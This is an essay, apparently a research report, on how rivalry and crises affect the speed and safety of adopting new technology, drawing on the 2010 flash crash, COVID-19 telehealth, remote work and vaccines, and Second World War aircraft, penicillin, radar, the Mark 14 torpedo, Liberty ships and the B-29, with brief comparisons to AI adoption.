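Regulators had introduced circuit breakers for the whole American stock market after the crash of 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them. The five-second pause already in place in Chicago did work. Within two weeks of the fall, the SEC proposed pausing any single stock that moved by 10% in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*. The SEC also banned stub quotes from December 2010.

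In April 2011, the exchanges filed a plan with the SEC for a more elaborate system, which replaced the first single-stock pauses. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the system sets a band around each stock's recent price. If the best offer to buy or sell reaches the far edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Economists at the SEC found no sign that an early version reduced clearly mistaken trades. Regulators had also made the circuit breakers for the whole market more sensitive, and these did better in March 2020. An industry panel, the MWCB Working Group, concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm.

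The safeguard most relevant to Knight, the SEC's market access rule, was already law. Adopted in November 2010, it required every broker to have automatic controls against mistaken orders. Before 2010, some brokers had let fast clients send orders to an exchange without any checks, because even a short check could make an order arrive after a competitor's. This is the clearest case in trading of competition removing a safeguard. Because the new rule applied to every broker, as the inspections of 1852 had applied to all passenger steamboats, a broker that checked its orders would no longer lose clients to one that did not.

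But the rule left brokers to judge their own controls, and Knight decided that its controls complied. Its chief executive signed the yearly certificate five months before the accident. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

### Why corporate bonds took longer

Firms that trade corporate bonds want profit as much as firms that trade shares, but they automated later. A large company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Many bonds go days or weeks without a trade, so a computer often has no recent price to work from. For a long time, an investor who wanted to sell a bond phoned a dealer, who might buy it with their firm's own money and hold it until a buyer turned up. A faster computer could not supply that money or find a buyer when there was none.

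Dealers also had a reason not to hurry, because they earned more when customers found it hard to compare prices. Regulators never forced bond trading onto fast public exchanges the way Regulation NMS did for shares. From 2002, dealers had to report their trades to a public system, TRACE, which provided more price data for computer models. Electronic platforms then grew mostly by sending a customer's request to several dealers at once. By the early 2020s, they handled roughly a third to a half of trading in the safer corporate bonds, long after share trading had become almost entirely electronic.

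### Which uses of AI are like share trading?

The race in shares depended on a digital product, almost instant feedback, a prize that went mostly to the winner, and complements that were largely in place by 2005. Few uses of AI combine all of these:

| Use of AI | Digital product? | Fast feedback? | Winner takes most? | Few complements needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Yes | Usually | Often | For attackers more than defenders |
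| Writing software | Yes | Often, from tests | Sometimes | Partly |
| AI research | Yes | Hours to months | Disputed | No, it needs huge computing power |
| Customer service | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Medical diagnosis | Partly | Often slow | No | No |

Finding flaws in software comes closest to trading. An attacker who discovers a flaw first can exploit it until the defenders repair it, so both sides have reason to use the best AI at once. But a repair helps only after organisations install it, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to do so. Writing software also has a digital product and fast feedback, which fits Narayanan's remark that firms took up coding agents particularly quickly, but a software company that is a week behind its rival can still sell its product.

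AI research is the most disputed case. The AI Futures Project expects a small lead to grow as AI speeds up its own development, while Narayanan doubts that any single milestone will bring economic rewards. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI companies have much the same reason to race as the trading firms did.

Fast feedback speeds adoption but doesn't necessarily make it safer. A trading firm learns within milliseconds whether it won a race to trade, but Knight's faulty code sat on its servers for seven years before anything activated it. A coding agent's work can likewise pass every test and still contain a fault that appears only years later, in conditions nobody thought to test.

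## How much did the COVID-19 emergency speed up adoption?

In March 2020, the pandemic forced organisations across much of the world to change how they worked within a few weeks. Because the pressure didn't come from competitors, this is only indirect evidence about rivalry. But the pandemic put more pressure on most organisations than a competitor ever does, so a delay that persisted through it would probably persist under competition too.

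Two of the best-measured changes in the United States are working from home and telehealth, which is medical care by video or telephone:

| | Before | Peak | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients using telehealth in the year | Under 3% (2019) | 48% (2020) | 25% (2023) | 23% (2025) |
| Paid work done from home | About 5% (2019) | About half (May–October 2020) | About 25% (early 2025) | About 26% (July 2026) |

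### Telehealth

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Before the COVID-19 emergency, its patients had telephones and many could make video calls, but Medicare rarely paid doctors to use them. According to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved clinic for the video call. The doctor had to have treated the patient within the past three years and usually needed a licence in the patient's state.

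The government began lifting the payment limits on 17 March 2020. Patients anywhere could have appointments at home, some by ordinary telephone, and Medicare covered 140 more services. Samson, Couture and colleagues (2023), in *Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State*, counted about 861,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 53 million in 2020. The increase made up for less than a third of the in-person visits lost that year.

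Payment rules were not the only obstacle. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans could offer telehealth before the pandemic, yet it made up less than 1% of their patients' visits. Samson and colleagues think this was because the plans mostly used national telehealth companies instead of patients' own doctors. In March 2020 the rules changed just as patients became afraid of waiting rooms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the growth in telehealth.

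Telehealth use later fell more in some specialties than in others. It accounted for 57% of visits to mental health specialists in April 2020 and still 35% at the end of 2021. Among endocrinologists, who treat conditions such as diabetes, it fell from half of visits to about a tenth. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (CMS, 2026) shows that the share of patients using telehealth at all has roughly halved since 2020.

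An emergency can remove a rule in days without settling what should replace it. Congress made the new telehealth rules permanent for mental health care but has extended most of the others only temporarily. After the temporary rules lapsed during a government shutdown in October 2025, Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* that telehealth's share of visits by patients in traditional Medicare fell by 24% within 17 days. They think doctors were unsure whether Medicare would pay them. Congress restored the rules in November, let them lapse briefly again in January 2026, and then extended them to the end of 2027.

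The government also relaxed its enforcement of medical privacy law for video calls, which let doctors use ordinary consumer apps (CMS 2021). KFF cites an official investigation that found high-risk billing by only 0.2% of telehealth providers in the first year, which is reassuring about fraud but doesn't show whether patients' privacy suffered.

### Working from home

Before the pandemic, Americans worked about 5% of full working days from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, predicted that the share would settle at 20%, and it has since stayed above that. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, calculate that the pandemic caused a lasting increase equal to almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth.

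Before the pandemic, most office workers already had a computer, an internet connection and access to video calls. One obstacle to working from home was stigma, since people who asked to do it could seem less committed. Another was coordination. If one member of a ten-person team stays home, the other nine still meet in a room and that person misses much of what they say, but if all ten stay home, they hold every meeting online and put every document where the others can find it. A firm that let a few people try working from home would therefore have learned little about how well it would work if everyone did it.

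Lockdowns made whole teams start working from home at the same time, and many people found that it went better than they had expected. They also had far less to rebuild than the factory owners who adopted electricity. The average employee spent 15 hours and $561 setting up at home, according to the World Economic Forum (2021).

The size of the increase in working from home is disputed. Using surveys that had the same questions before and after the lockdowns, researchers at the American think tank AEI found that it tripled between 2019 and 2020, whereas Barrero and colleagues' figures imply an eightfold rise. The AEI researchers put the overall increase at about half of what those figures imply, which would still equal roughly 20 years of pre-pandemic growth. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) found that survey estimates differ much less once researchers allow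 for differences in whom they ask and what they count. Its preferred estimate for 2025 was that a quarter of paid workdays were worked from home.

Even on AEI's lower estimate, the pandemic greatly shortened the diffusion lag, though mainly for office work. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees still worked entirely on site. Working from home has also declined a little among people with graduate degrees, who do it most, from 36.0% of their working days in 2023 to 32.7% in 2026.

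### Vaccines in eleven months

Video calls were an old technology, but in January 2020 nobody had a vaccine against COVID-19. The fastest vaccine developed before then, against mumps, had taken about four years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | The American company Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design |
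| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it |

Vaccine companies usually finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, and they expand production only when they are fairly sure the product works. This protects their money but adds years to development. In 2020 they planned the large trials while the small ones were still running and made doses before they had the results. Regulators read the data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

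Governments bore much of the financial risk, as they had when they paid to expand penicillin production during the Second World War. The United States committed more than $10 billion and backed six vaccines, knowing that some would probably fail. By the end of February 2021, its regulators had authorised three of the six. Pfizer turned down American development money, but the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, received a large grant from the German government.

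The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine still had to pass the decisive test, a trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers had to wait for participants to catch the virus. They counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which meant that the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. More money could not have produced this result much sooner. It came quickly because the virus was spreading so widely, whereas a trial for a rare disease might have needed years to collect 170 cases.

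Regulators accepted a shorter follow-up than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. A trial that vaccinates 22,000 people is also too small to detect very rare side effects. If a vaccine harms one person in 100,000, such a trial would include about 0.2 cases on average. Doctors found the rare blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine only after millions of people had received it.

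Most of the work was also done before those eleven months began. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the genetic instructions in these vaccines, so that it set off less inflammation. By 2017 scientists studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. A similar emergency in 1990 could not have produced these vaccines in a year, however much governments spent.

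National rivalry did lead Russia to approve a vaccine without waiting for the large trial. It gave approval on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 volunteers, and named the vaccine Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, three days before Britain. Skipping this safeguard gained Russia very little time, partly because it still had to produce the doses. Sputnik V did well in a later trial, although outside scientists questioned the data.

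Competing companies behaved differently. In September 2020, the heads of nine vaccine developers publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They all depended on public trust, and a bad vaccine from one company could have put people off the others.

### Remote schooling

Schools switched to much the same technology as offices in the same weeks, but with far worse results. At their peak, school closures affected about 1.5 billion pupils worldwide.

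The Netherlands was probably one of the easier places to teach children at home, since its schools closed for only eight weeks and nearly every household had a fast internet connection. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021), in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared the test results of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils with those of earlier years and found that the pupils had fallen behind by about a fifth of a school year. This was roughly the length of the closure, which suggests they learned almost nothing at home. The losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education.

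Many American schools stayed remote for much longer. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, 2022) found that pupils fell further behind where schools taught remotely for longer. Pupils in high-poverty schools that were remote for most of 2020–21 lost about half a year of normal progress in mathematics. Almost all American schools returned to ordinary classes in autumn 2021.

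Remote schooling was among the fastest adoptions in history by number of users, but effective use had hardly begun. An office worker at home already knew the job and could usually work alone for an hour, while a seven-year-old needed an adult nearby. Teachers had neither the training nor the materials to hold a class's attention through a screen. Schools could get laptops to pupils within months, but they could not supply the supervision, training and materials.

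### What British firms adopted

Riom and Valero surveyed 375 British businesses in July 2020 for *The business response to Covid-19*. More than 60% had adopted new technologies or management practices since the pandemic began, and a third had invested in new digital capabilities. Over 90% of the adopters expected to keep the changes (LSE, 2020). A year later, Oliveira-Cunha, Riom and Valero surveyed 425 businesses for *The business response to Covid-19 one year on*. By then 75% had adopted digital technologies, 55% had new digital capabilities and nearly 70% had new management practices.

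These figures may overstate the effect of the pandemic, because some of the firms would have bought new software in an ordinary year. They also count a firm that started using one new program the same as one that rebuilt its whole ordering system. The high figure for management practices is more informative, because it suggests that many firms changed how they worked as well as what they bought. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha (2021), in *COVID-19 spurred a wave of new technology adoption by UK businesses*, found a stronger response among larger firms and those that already used more digital technology, so even a shock that hit the whole country had more effect on firms with more of the complements in place.

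### How far the comparison goes

The pandemic pushed everyone to change at once, whereas a competitor puts pressure on one firm at a time. This difference matters most for working from home, because much of the difficulty was getting colleagues, customers and suppliers to change together. A law firm that rushes to use AI because of a rival still has to deal with courts and clients that have not changed. Rivalry can eventually change a whole industry, but it does not make everyone start at the same time.

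Lockdowns made waiting more harmful, and they also took away the old methods by closing offices and classrooms. A new method then only had to be better than nothing, so even a poor video lesson was worth having when the school was shut. Competition rarely takes the old method away, though a war can. A company considering AI usually has employees who already do the work, and the AI has to be better or cheaper than they are.

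Rivals also have less reason to help one another. In 2020, Chinese researchers published the virus's genome, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed a vaccine together. Firms and states competing over AI may keep what they know to themselves, which would slow learning even as each of them hurries.

Finally, most of the technology that spread in 2020 was mature. People had used video calls for years and knew roughly when they failed, but AI agents are newer and people know less about their failures. After a sudden shock, organisations could start using agents at once, as schools did with video, before anyone had worked out how to use them well.

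## How fast did the Second World War bring new technology into use, and what did the haste cost?

American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,000 in 1944. Over roughly the same years, penicillin went from a few laboratory flasks to field hospitals in Normandy, and a new kind of radar went from a university laboratory to ships and bombers. The pressure came from enemies who were improving their own weapons, so the war is more direct evidence about rivalry than the pandemic is. It also left a record of what went wrong, including torpedoes that did not explode and ships that broke in two.

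### Aircraft

In May 1940, with German armies overrunning France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. According to Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country did not have the capacity to build them. The official figures in *Aircraft and Equipment*, which include some American-financed production in Canada, show what happened:

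| Year | All military aircraft | Fighters | Heavy bombers | Very heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 1,689 | 61 | 0 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 4,421 | 318 | 1 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 10,780 | 2,615 | 3 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 24,005 | 9,524 | 92 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 38,895 | 15,173 | 1,161 |
| 1945 (to August) | 45,377 | 20,764 | 4,199 | 2,507 |

The industry had a head start. The B-17 and B-24, the main heavy bombers, had both flown before 1940, and British and French orders had already paid for some new plants. Car makers had used assembly lines for decades, but aircraft makers still built planes almost by hand. A visiting Ford executive compared the work at one San Diego factory to a tailor fitting a suit.

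They had a good reason to work that way, because peacetime orders were small and irregular. Suppose special tools for an assembly line cost $10 million and save $20,000 on each plane. The tools pay for themselves after 500 planes, so it makes sense to buy them for an order of 5,000 but not for an order of 50. The delay was therefore largely a choice, and the war ended it by making the orders larger.

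Building the lines still took time. Ford broke ground for its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941, but did not reach a plane an hour until 1944. Ilzetzki found that, across the industry, money spent on buildings took about nine months to turn into working floor space. The armed services helped by accepting standard models, which separate centres modified so that each change did not stop the line. Companies also sent more work to smaller feeder plants, whose share of the hours of work on a typical aircraft rose from 10% to 30%. News stories and company reports suggest that nearly half of the aircraft plants had adopted some mass-production technique by the end of the war.

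### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody purified penicillin, the substance responsible, until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford did so a decade later. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) recounts that the Oxford team could not make enough to test it properly on people, or get British drug companies to make it for them in wartime. In June 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States.

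They found help at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its staff suggested feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, which raised the yield enormously. A strain from a mouldy cantaloupe later produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. American companies also knew how to grow moulds in bulk. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that Pfizer had used a mould since 1919 to make citric acid for food and drink. In March 1944 Pfizer opened a penicillin plant with deep fermentation tanks in a former ice factory in Brooklyn.

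One patient needed about a million units of penicillin. In 1942 American firms made 40 million units a month, enough to treat about 40 people. They made roughly 21 billion units in 1943, 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945, and the 1945 output would have treated nearly seven million people. Gross and Sampat report that the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

The drug companies were reluctant at first to build fermentation plants for penicillin, although their country was about to enter the war. Chemists were also trying to synthesise the drug, and some promised success within months. Synthesis would have made a new plant worthless, and fear of this reportedly slowed investment. Government officials had to persuade the companies to build, help them get equipment and bring them together to share what they knew.

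Britain had discovered penicillin and was in greater danger than the United States, yet it expanded production more slowly. *Alexander Fleming* attributes this to air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials. British officials and scientists wanted to produce more, so this is one of the war's clearest cases of delay caused by a lack of capacity.

Testing continued throughout. Because penicillin was scarce, the companies let a central committee distribute it to hospitals, which got it free in return for detailed case reports. These reports covered more than 10,000 patients.

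### Microwave radar

Radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo from a ship or plane. Several countries had it by 1939, but most sets used waves a metre or more long. The width of a radar beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A fairly narrow beam of 7 degrees needs an antenna 15 metres across if the wavelength is 1.5 metres, but only one metre across if it is 10 centimetres, which is small enough for a bomber or a small escort ship. However, nobody could yet generate such short waves with enough power.

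John Randall and Harry Boot solved this at the University of Birmingham with the cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollow chambers in which electrons generate powerful microwaves.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | Randall and Boot run their first cavity magnetron |
| September 1940 | A British mission led by Henry Tizard takes one to the United States |
| November 1940 | The Radiation Laboratory opens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
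| January 1941 | The laboratory tests radar sets on the roofs of MIT |
| March 1941 | A British escort ship, HMS *Orchis*, goes to sea with microwave radar |
| 1942 | American warships begin to receive factory-made microwave sets |
| Early 1943 | British bombers and submarine-hunting aircraft begin to use microwave radar |
| February 1944 | American gunners at Anzio, in Italy, use it to aim anti-aircraft guns |

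Radar hardly featured in American military plans at the start of the war. The Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar of all wavelengths, and another $300 million worth of equipment for jamming enemy radar.

The scientists had expected to hand over a working model for manufacturers to copy, but Gross and Sampat describe a much larger job. Few companies had made such equipment, and those that had were busy. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment, special tools and trained engineers, and some had to invent new ways of packing the sets. Companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn. At the front, soldiers misused new devices or gave up on them after one failure, so scientists went there to install them, train the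 operators and work out tactics.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of the learning comes only from use. The United States sped up that learning by sending experts to do it where the technology was being used. Few companies selling AI could afford to do the same for every customer.

All three technologies had the highest priority, yet each still took about three or four years to go from the decision to expand it to large-scale use. That is very fast by peacetime standards, but it suggests how much delay remained even when money and willingness were not lacking.

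### Orders, factories, patents and materials

The government took over most of the financial risk. Under the usual aircraft contract, it repaid a company's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane, so a manufacturer could buy tools and hire workers without relying on future sales. By the end of the war, the law limited manufacturers' markup on each plane to 4%.

The government also paid for factories, many of which it owned and leased to the companies that ran them. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) reports that the government's plant and equipment added about 8% to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944.

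Materials went to war production first. The United States stopped making private cars in February 1942. *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (Conversable Economist, 2023) cites Field's figures that builders started 619,500 homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944. Steel and workers became available for bombers partly because civilians went without new cars and homes. A company racing a competitor can't force the rest of the economy to give up resources in this way.

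The government relied more on bargaining than on force to get patents shared. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran most civilian research for the war. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign because they did not want to lend their best people to the government and then find a competitor using the results. The compromise let a company patent what it invented and gave the government a free licence for military purposes. The stricter terms remained in medicine and at the big university laboratories, where the government had supplied much of the equipment or had a clear interest in control. For penicillin, officials also negotiated waivers so that companies could cooperate without breaking competition law.

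### The wartime research office

Bush's office began in June 1940 as a committee of eight people. Its yearly budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43, and it spent $536 million in all on more than 2,500 contracts. It could review a proposal within a week. Researchers usually started work based on a letter, weeks or months before anybody signed a contract. They had to report on a problem by a certain date but could choose how to approach it.

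When the office did not know which approach would work, it paid for several. In May 1942, five methods of making material for an atomic bomb looked equally promising, and its scientists proposed starting pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that any of them would work. They had dropped two by the following year. Funding several approaches at once wastes money but saves time, which makes sense if the enemy may be working on the same weapon.

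Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *Crisis Innovation* that regions with many of the office's contracts, including those around Boston and in what became Silicon Valley, produced more inventions for decades after the war and later gained more new companies and jobs. Early evidence suggests this happened because inventors and companies attracted others, not because federal money kept coming. Medical research received less than 5% of the budget but prepared the way for a surge in new drugs.

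Rivalry also slowed the spread of some inventions. From 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. At the height of the war it did so for more than half of the patents in sensitive fields such as radar and cryptography, and for 90% in some of these fields. Gross found that companies without government contracts moved away from patenting in these fields, and that secrecy held back commercial use and later inventions.

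Most of the ideas put to use during the war came from before it. Researchers who compared the wording of American patents found that breakthroughs, meaning patents unlike earlier ones but similar to many later ones, peaked in the early 1930s and fell during the war. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. The war sped up the steps between an existing idea and its wide use, so it is weaker evidence of how fast a threatened country can invent something new.

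### Did the war make factories more productive?

Popular accounts of American mobilisation often describe factories learning to do more with less. Ilzetzki used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants to test whether larger orders caused this improvement. Because plants that were already improving might have attracted more orders, Ilzetzki looked at changes in orders that came from changes in strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, bomber plants got more orders whether or not they were efficient.

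On average, a 1% rise in demand raised a plant's output from the same labour and floor space by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was roughly twice as large in plants that were already running their equipment unusually hard. These plants also did more to change how they worked. They sent more work to feeder plants after orders rose, and nearly all the plants that adopted mass-production methods were in this group. Some executives thought subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth, so the changes may not all have helped.

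Alexander Field argues that the war made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. Its growth is output growth minus 0.7 times labour growth and 0.3 times capital growth. Manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year between 1941 and 1948, so to keep productivity level, output had to grow by about 2% a year plus 0.7 times the growth of labour. It grew more slowly than that. Productivity had risen by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), it then fell by 1.4% a year up to 1948, which left it about 9% lower. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell by 5.1% a year.

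Field's explanation is that factories suddenly had to make things they had never made. In 1942 they replaced their machines, and managers and workers skilled at making peacetime products had to learn to make new ones. Companies hoarded materials, and production stopped and started. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* adds that Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942. Productivity improved in 1943, but not enough to make up the loss, and in 1944 new products disrupted the factories again. After the war, many of the specialised tools were scrapped.

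Both findings can be true, because learning to make one product faster does not help much if the product keeps changing. Suppose a plant cuts the time needed to build an old bomber from 60,000 hours to 20,000, then switches to a new bomber that takes 150,000 hours at first and 75,000 by the end. Productivity rises quickly during each run. But if the new bomber is worth three of the old ones, the plant ends up spending 25,000 hours on the equivalent of one old bomber, compared with 20,000 before the switch. If it is worth four, the plant spends 18,750 hours and has improved. Field uses the B-24 and the B-29 to make this point. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, and no market price shows how much better it was.

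Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another and shows that those with more orders improved more. This comparison leaves out any trouble that hit all the plants equally, and his figures begin in 1942, when the changeover was already under way. Field, by contrast, covers all of manufacturing, including industries that had lost their materials to the aircraft plants.

Field's estimates for the war years are uncertain because about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which were not sold in an ordinary market. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because the economy was mostly civilian in both years. It suggests that extreme pressure can make people in a favoured industry learn very quickly without making the economy more productive. An organisation that rushes to reorganise around AI could likewise learn quickly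 without becoming more productive if it has to start again with each new generation of models.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that often ran under its target or hit it without exploding. The navy had developed it in the 1930s at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. It was meant to pass beneath a ship and explode when a secret magnetic trigger sensed the hull. If it struck the side instead, a pin in the nose was supposed to set it off.

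The navy had tested a magnetic trigger against a real ship only in 1926, when it fired two shots and one failed. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, and during the Depression the navy did not want to blow them up. Newport tested the Mark 14 with water-filled practice heads, which were lighter than real warheads.

| Fault | How the navy found and fixed it | Months after Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|
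| It ran about 10 feet too deep | Submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through a net in June 1942. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance disputed the test, then confirmed the fault in August | 8 |
| The magnetic trigger went off early or not at all | Admiral Chester Nimitz had submarines at Pearl Harbor switch it off in June 1943 | 18 |
| The pin jammed when the torpedo hit squarely | Submariners fired at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane. They had a better pin by the end of September 1943 | Almost 22 |

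The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, at first blamed the crews for aiming badly or neglecting maintenance. Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the magnetic trigger and now commanded submarines in Australia, kept it in use for months after Nimitz gave it up.

Each fault also made the next harder to find. While torpedoes ran too deep, few struck a hull, so nobody could learn that the pin was weak. Once the depth was corrected, most failures were blamed on the magnetic trigger. In July 1943, with the trigger switched off, the submarine *Tinosa* fired one torpedo after another at a stationary Japanese ship from an ideal position. Nearly all of them hit and failed to explode, and the captain took the last one home for examination. In the crane tests, the best shots, those that hit at a right angle, were the most likely to fail, and about seven in ten did.

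Wartime haste caused none of these faults. The navy had about fifteen years of peace in which to find them. The German navy, which also went to war with poorly tested torpedoes, had similar trouble in 1939 and 1940. War made the faults harder to investigate, because torpedoes were scarce in 1942 and a commander could reasonably hesitate to use them up on tests. But war also exposed the faults, and without it the Mark 14 might have stayed in service for years with a good reputation.

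### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers to replace ships sunk by German submarines. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. The yards saved time by welding the hull together from large sections instead of riveting it plate by plate, and new workers could learn welding much faster than riveting.

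Some of the hulls cracked. The most famous case was a welded tanker of another type, the *Schenectady*, which broke almost in two in January 1943 while docked in calm water in Oregon. In 1946 an official board reported on 4,694 welded merchant ships, including the Liberty ships. It found that 970 had suffered fractures, most of them minor. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

The steel in the hulls became brittle in the cold, as Constance Tipper at Cambridge helped to show, and the hatches' square corners concentrated the strain. Poor welds, which many people suspected first, started some of the cracks. A welded hull is in effect a single piece of steel, so a crack can run right round it instead of stopping at the edge of a plate, as it usually does in a riveted hull. The yards rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks from spreading, without halting production.

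In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Peter Thompson (2001) used the fracture records to examine whether the yards had sacrificed quality for speed. To some extent they had, since fractures were more common in ships built faster and with less labour. But the loss of quality was small and explained only a little of the rise in output per worker, much less than new equipment did.

Haste was therefore one of several causes. It led the yards to weld on a huge scale before anyone fully understood how welded steel behaved in the cold, and it made some of the work worse. The cracking of welded bridges in Belgium between 1938 and 1940 had been a warning, but finding out exactly why they cracked would have taken years of research. The yards could not have done that research just by slowing down.

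### The B-29's engines

The B-29 bomber is the clearest case of harm from wartime speed. The army wanted a plane that could reach Japan, and in 1941 it ordered hundreds of them, more than a year before the first one flew. It had the plane, the engine and the factories developed at the same time.

The B-29 bomber's engine, the Wright R-3350, had 18 cylinders in two rings, one behind the other. Too little air reached the back ring, so the cylinders there overheated and their valves broke. Part of the casing was magnesium, which burns fiercely. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle. The crash killed all 11 people on board, including Boeing's chief test pilot, and about 20 on the ground.

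Factories built the B-29 bomber while engineers were still changing its design. The army had accepted 92 of the planes in 1943, but when General Henry Arnold went to Kansas in March 1944 to see the first group leave for Asia, none of the planes was ready. Mechanics spent about five weeks finishing them, often outdoors in the snow. On the B-29's first combat mission, against Bangkok that June, 98 took off and five were lost, none to enemy fire. The engines kept overheating for the rest of the war, though crews and mechanics learned to manage them better.

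The vaccine makers of 2020 also started production early, but they stored the doses until the trial results came in, so a failed vaccine would have wasted money without killing anyone. The army, by contrast, put crews into aircraft whose engines it knew were unreliable.

### When delay also kills

The people who ran these programmes could reply that waiting would have killed more people, and for the Liberty ships they would almost certainly have been right. Submarines sank more than a thousand Allied merchant ships in 1942. American yards delivered roughly 100 Liberty ships a month in 1943, so pausing for three months to improve the steel would have meant about 300 fewer ships. In the official count, eight welded merchant ships of all types were lost to fractures.

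The case for haste is weaker for the B-29. The first planes flew from India and China, where they had to carry in much of their own fuel, and they achieved little. The main bombing of Japan began only in November 1944, from islands that American forces had captured that summer. The army might therefore have lost little by spending a few more months on the engines, although it would also have had less time to train crews. The bombing killed several hundred thousand Japanese civilians, so whether getting the bomber sooner saved lives overall depends on how much the bombing shortened the war.

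The people who decided to take a risk were also not always the ones exposed to it. Gross and Sampat note that the wartime research office paid for trials of malaria drugs and an influenza vaccine, some of them on prisoners and people in institutions, which would not be allowed today. Doctors had used such people as test subjects in peacetime too, but the war made the practice easier to justify.

That reply does not work for the torpedo. A commander who sends out a weapon early accepts some failures in order to have it sooner, but the navy gained nothing by failing to test the Mark 14. The net tests in Australia and the crane tests in Hawaii gave clear results within days or weeks and used up a few torpedoes. By then, submarine crews had been risking their lives for months to deliver weapons that did not work.

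## Why have armed forces resisted new technology even under grave threat?

The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed submarine crews when the Mark 14 torpedo failed. Forty years earlier, it had rejected a far better way of aiming guns. The historian Elting Morison (1950) studied that rejection to find out why people in the military would turn down something that helped them fight.

### Guns that could follow a target

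When a ship rolls, its guns swing up and down with it. Until 1898, a naval gunner set the barrel for the estimated range, waited for the roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Telescopic sights existed, but gunners rarely used them because the recoil drove the eyepiece into their eyes.

That year Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed during practice in rough seas that one gunner was shooting much better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was turning the elevating wheel back and forth to offset the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears on all the guns so every gunner could do this, and mounted the telescopes so they no longer recoiled with the barrel. He also had the crews practise every day on a small moving target.

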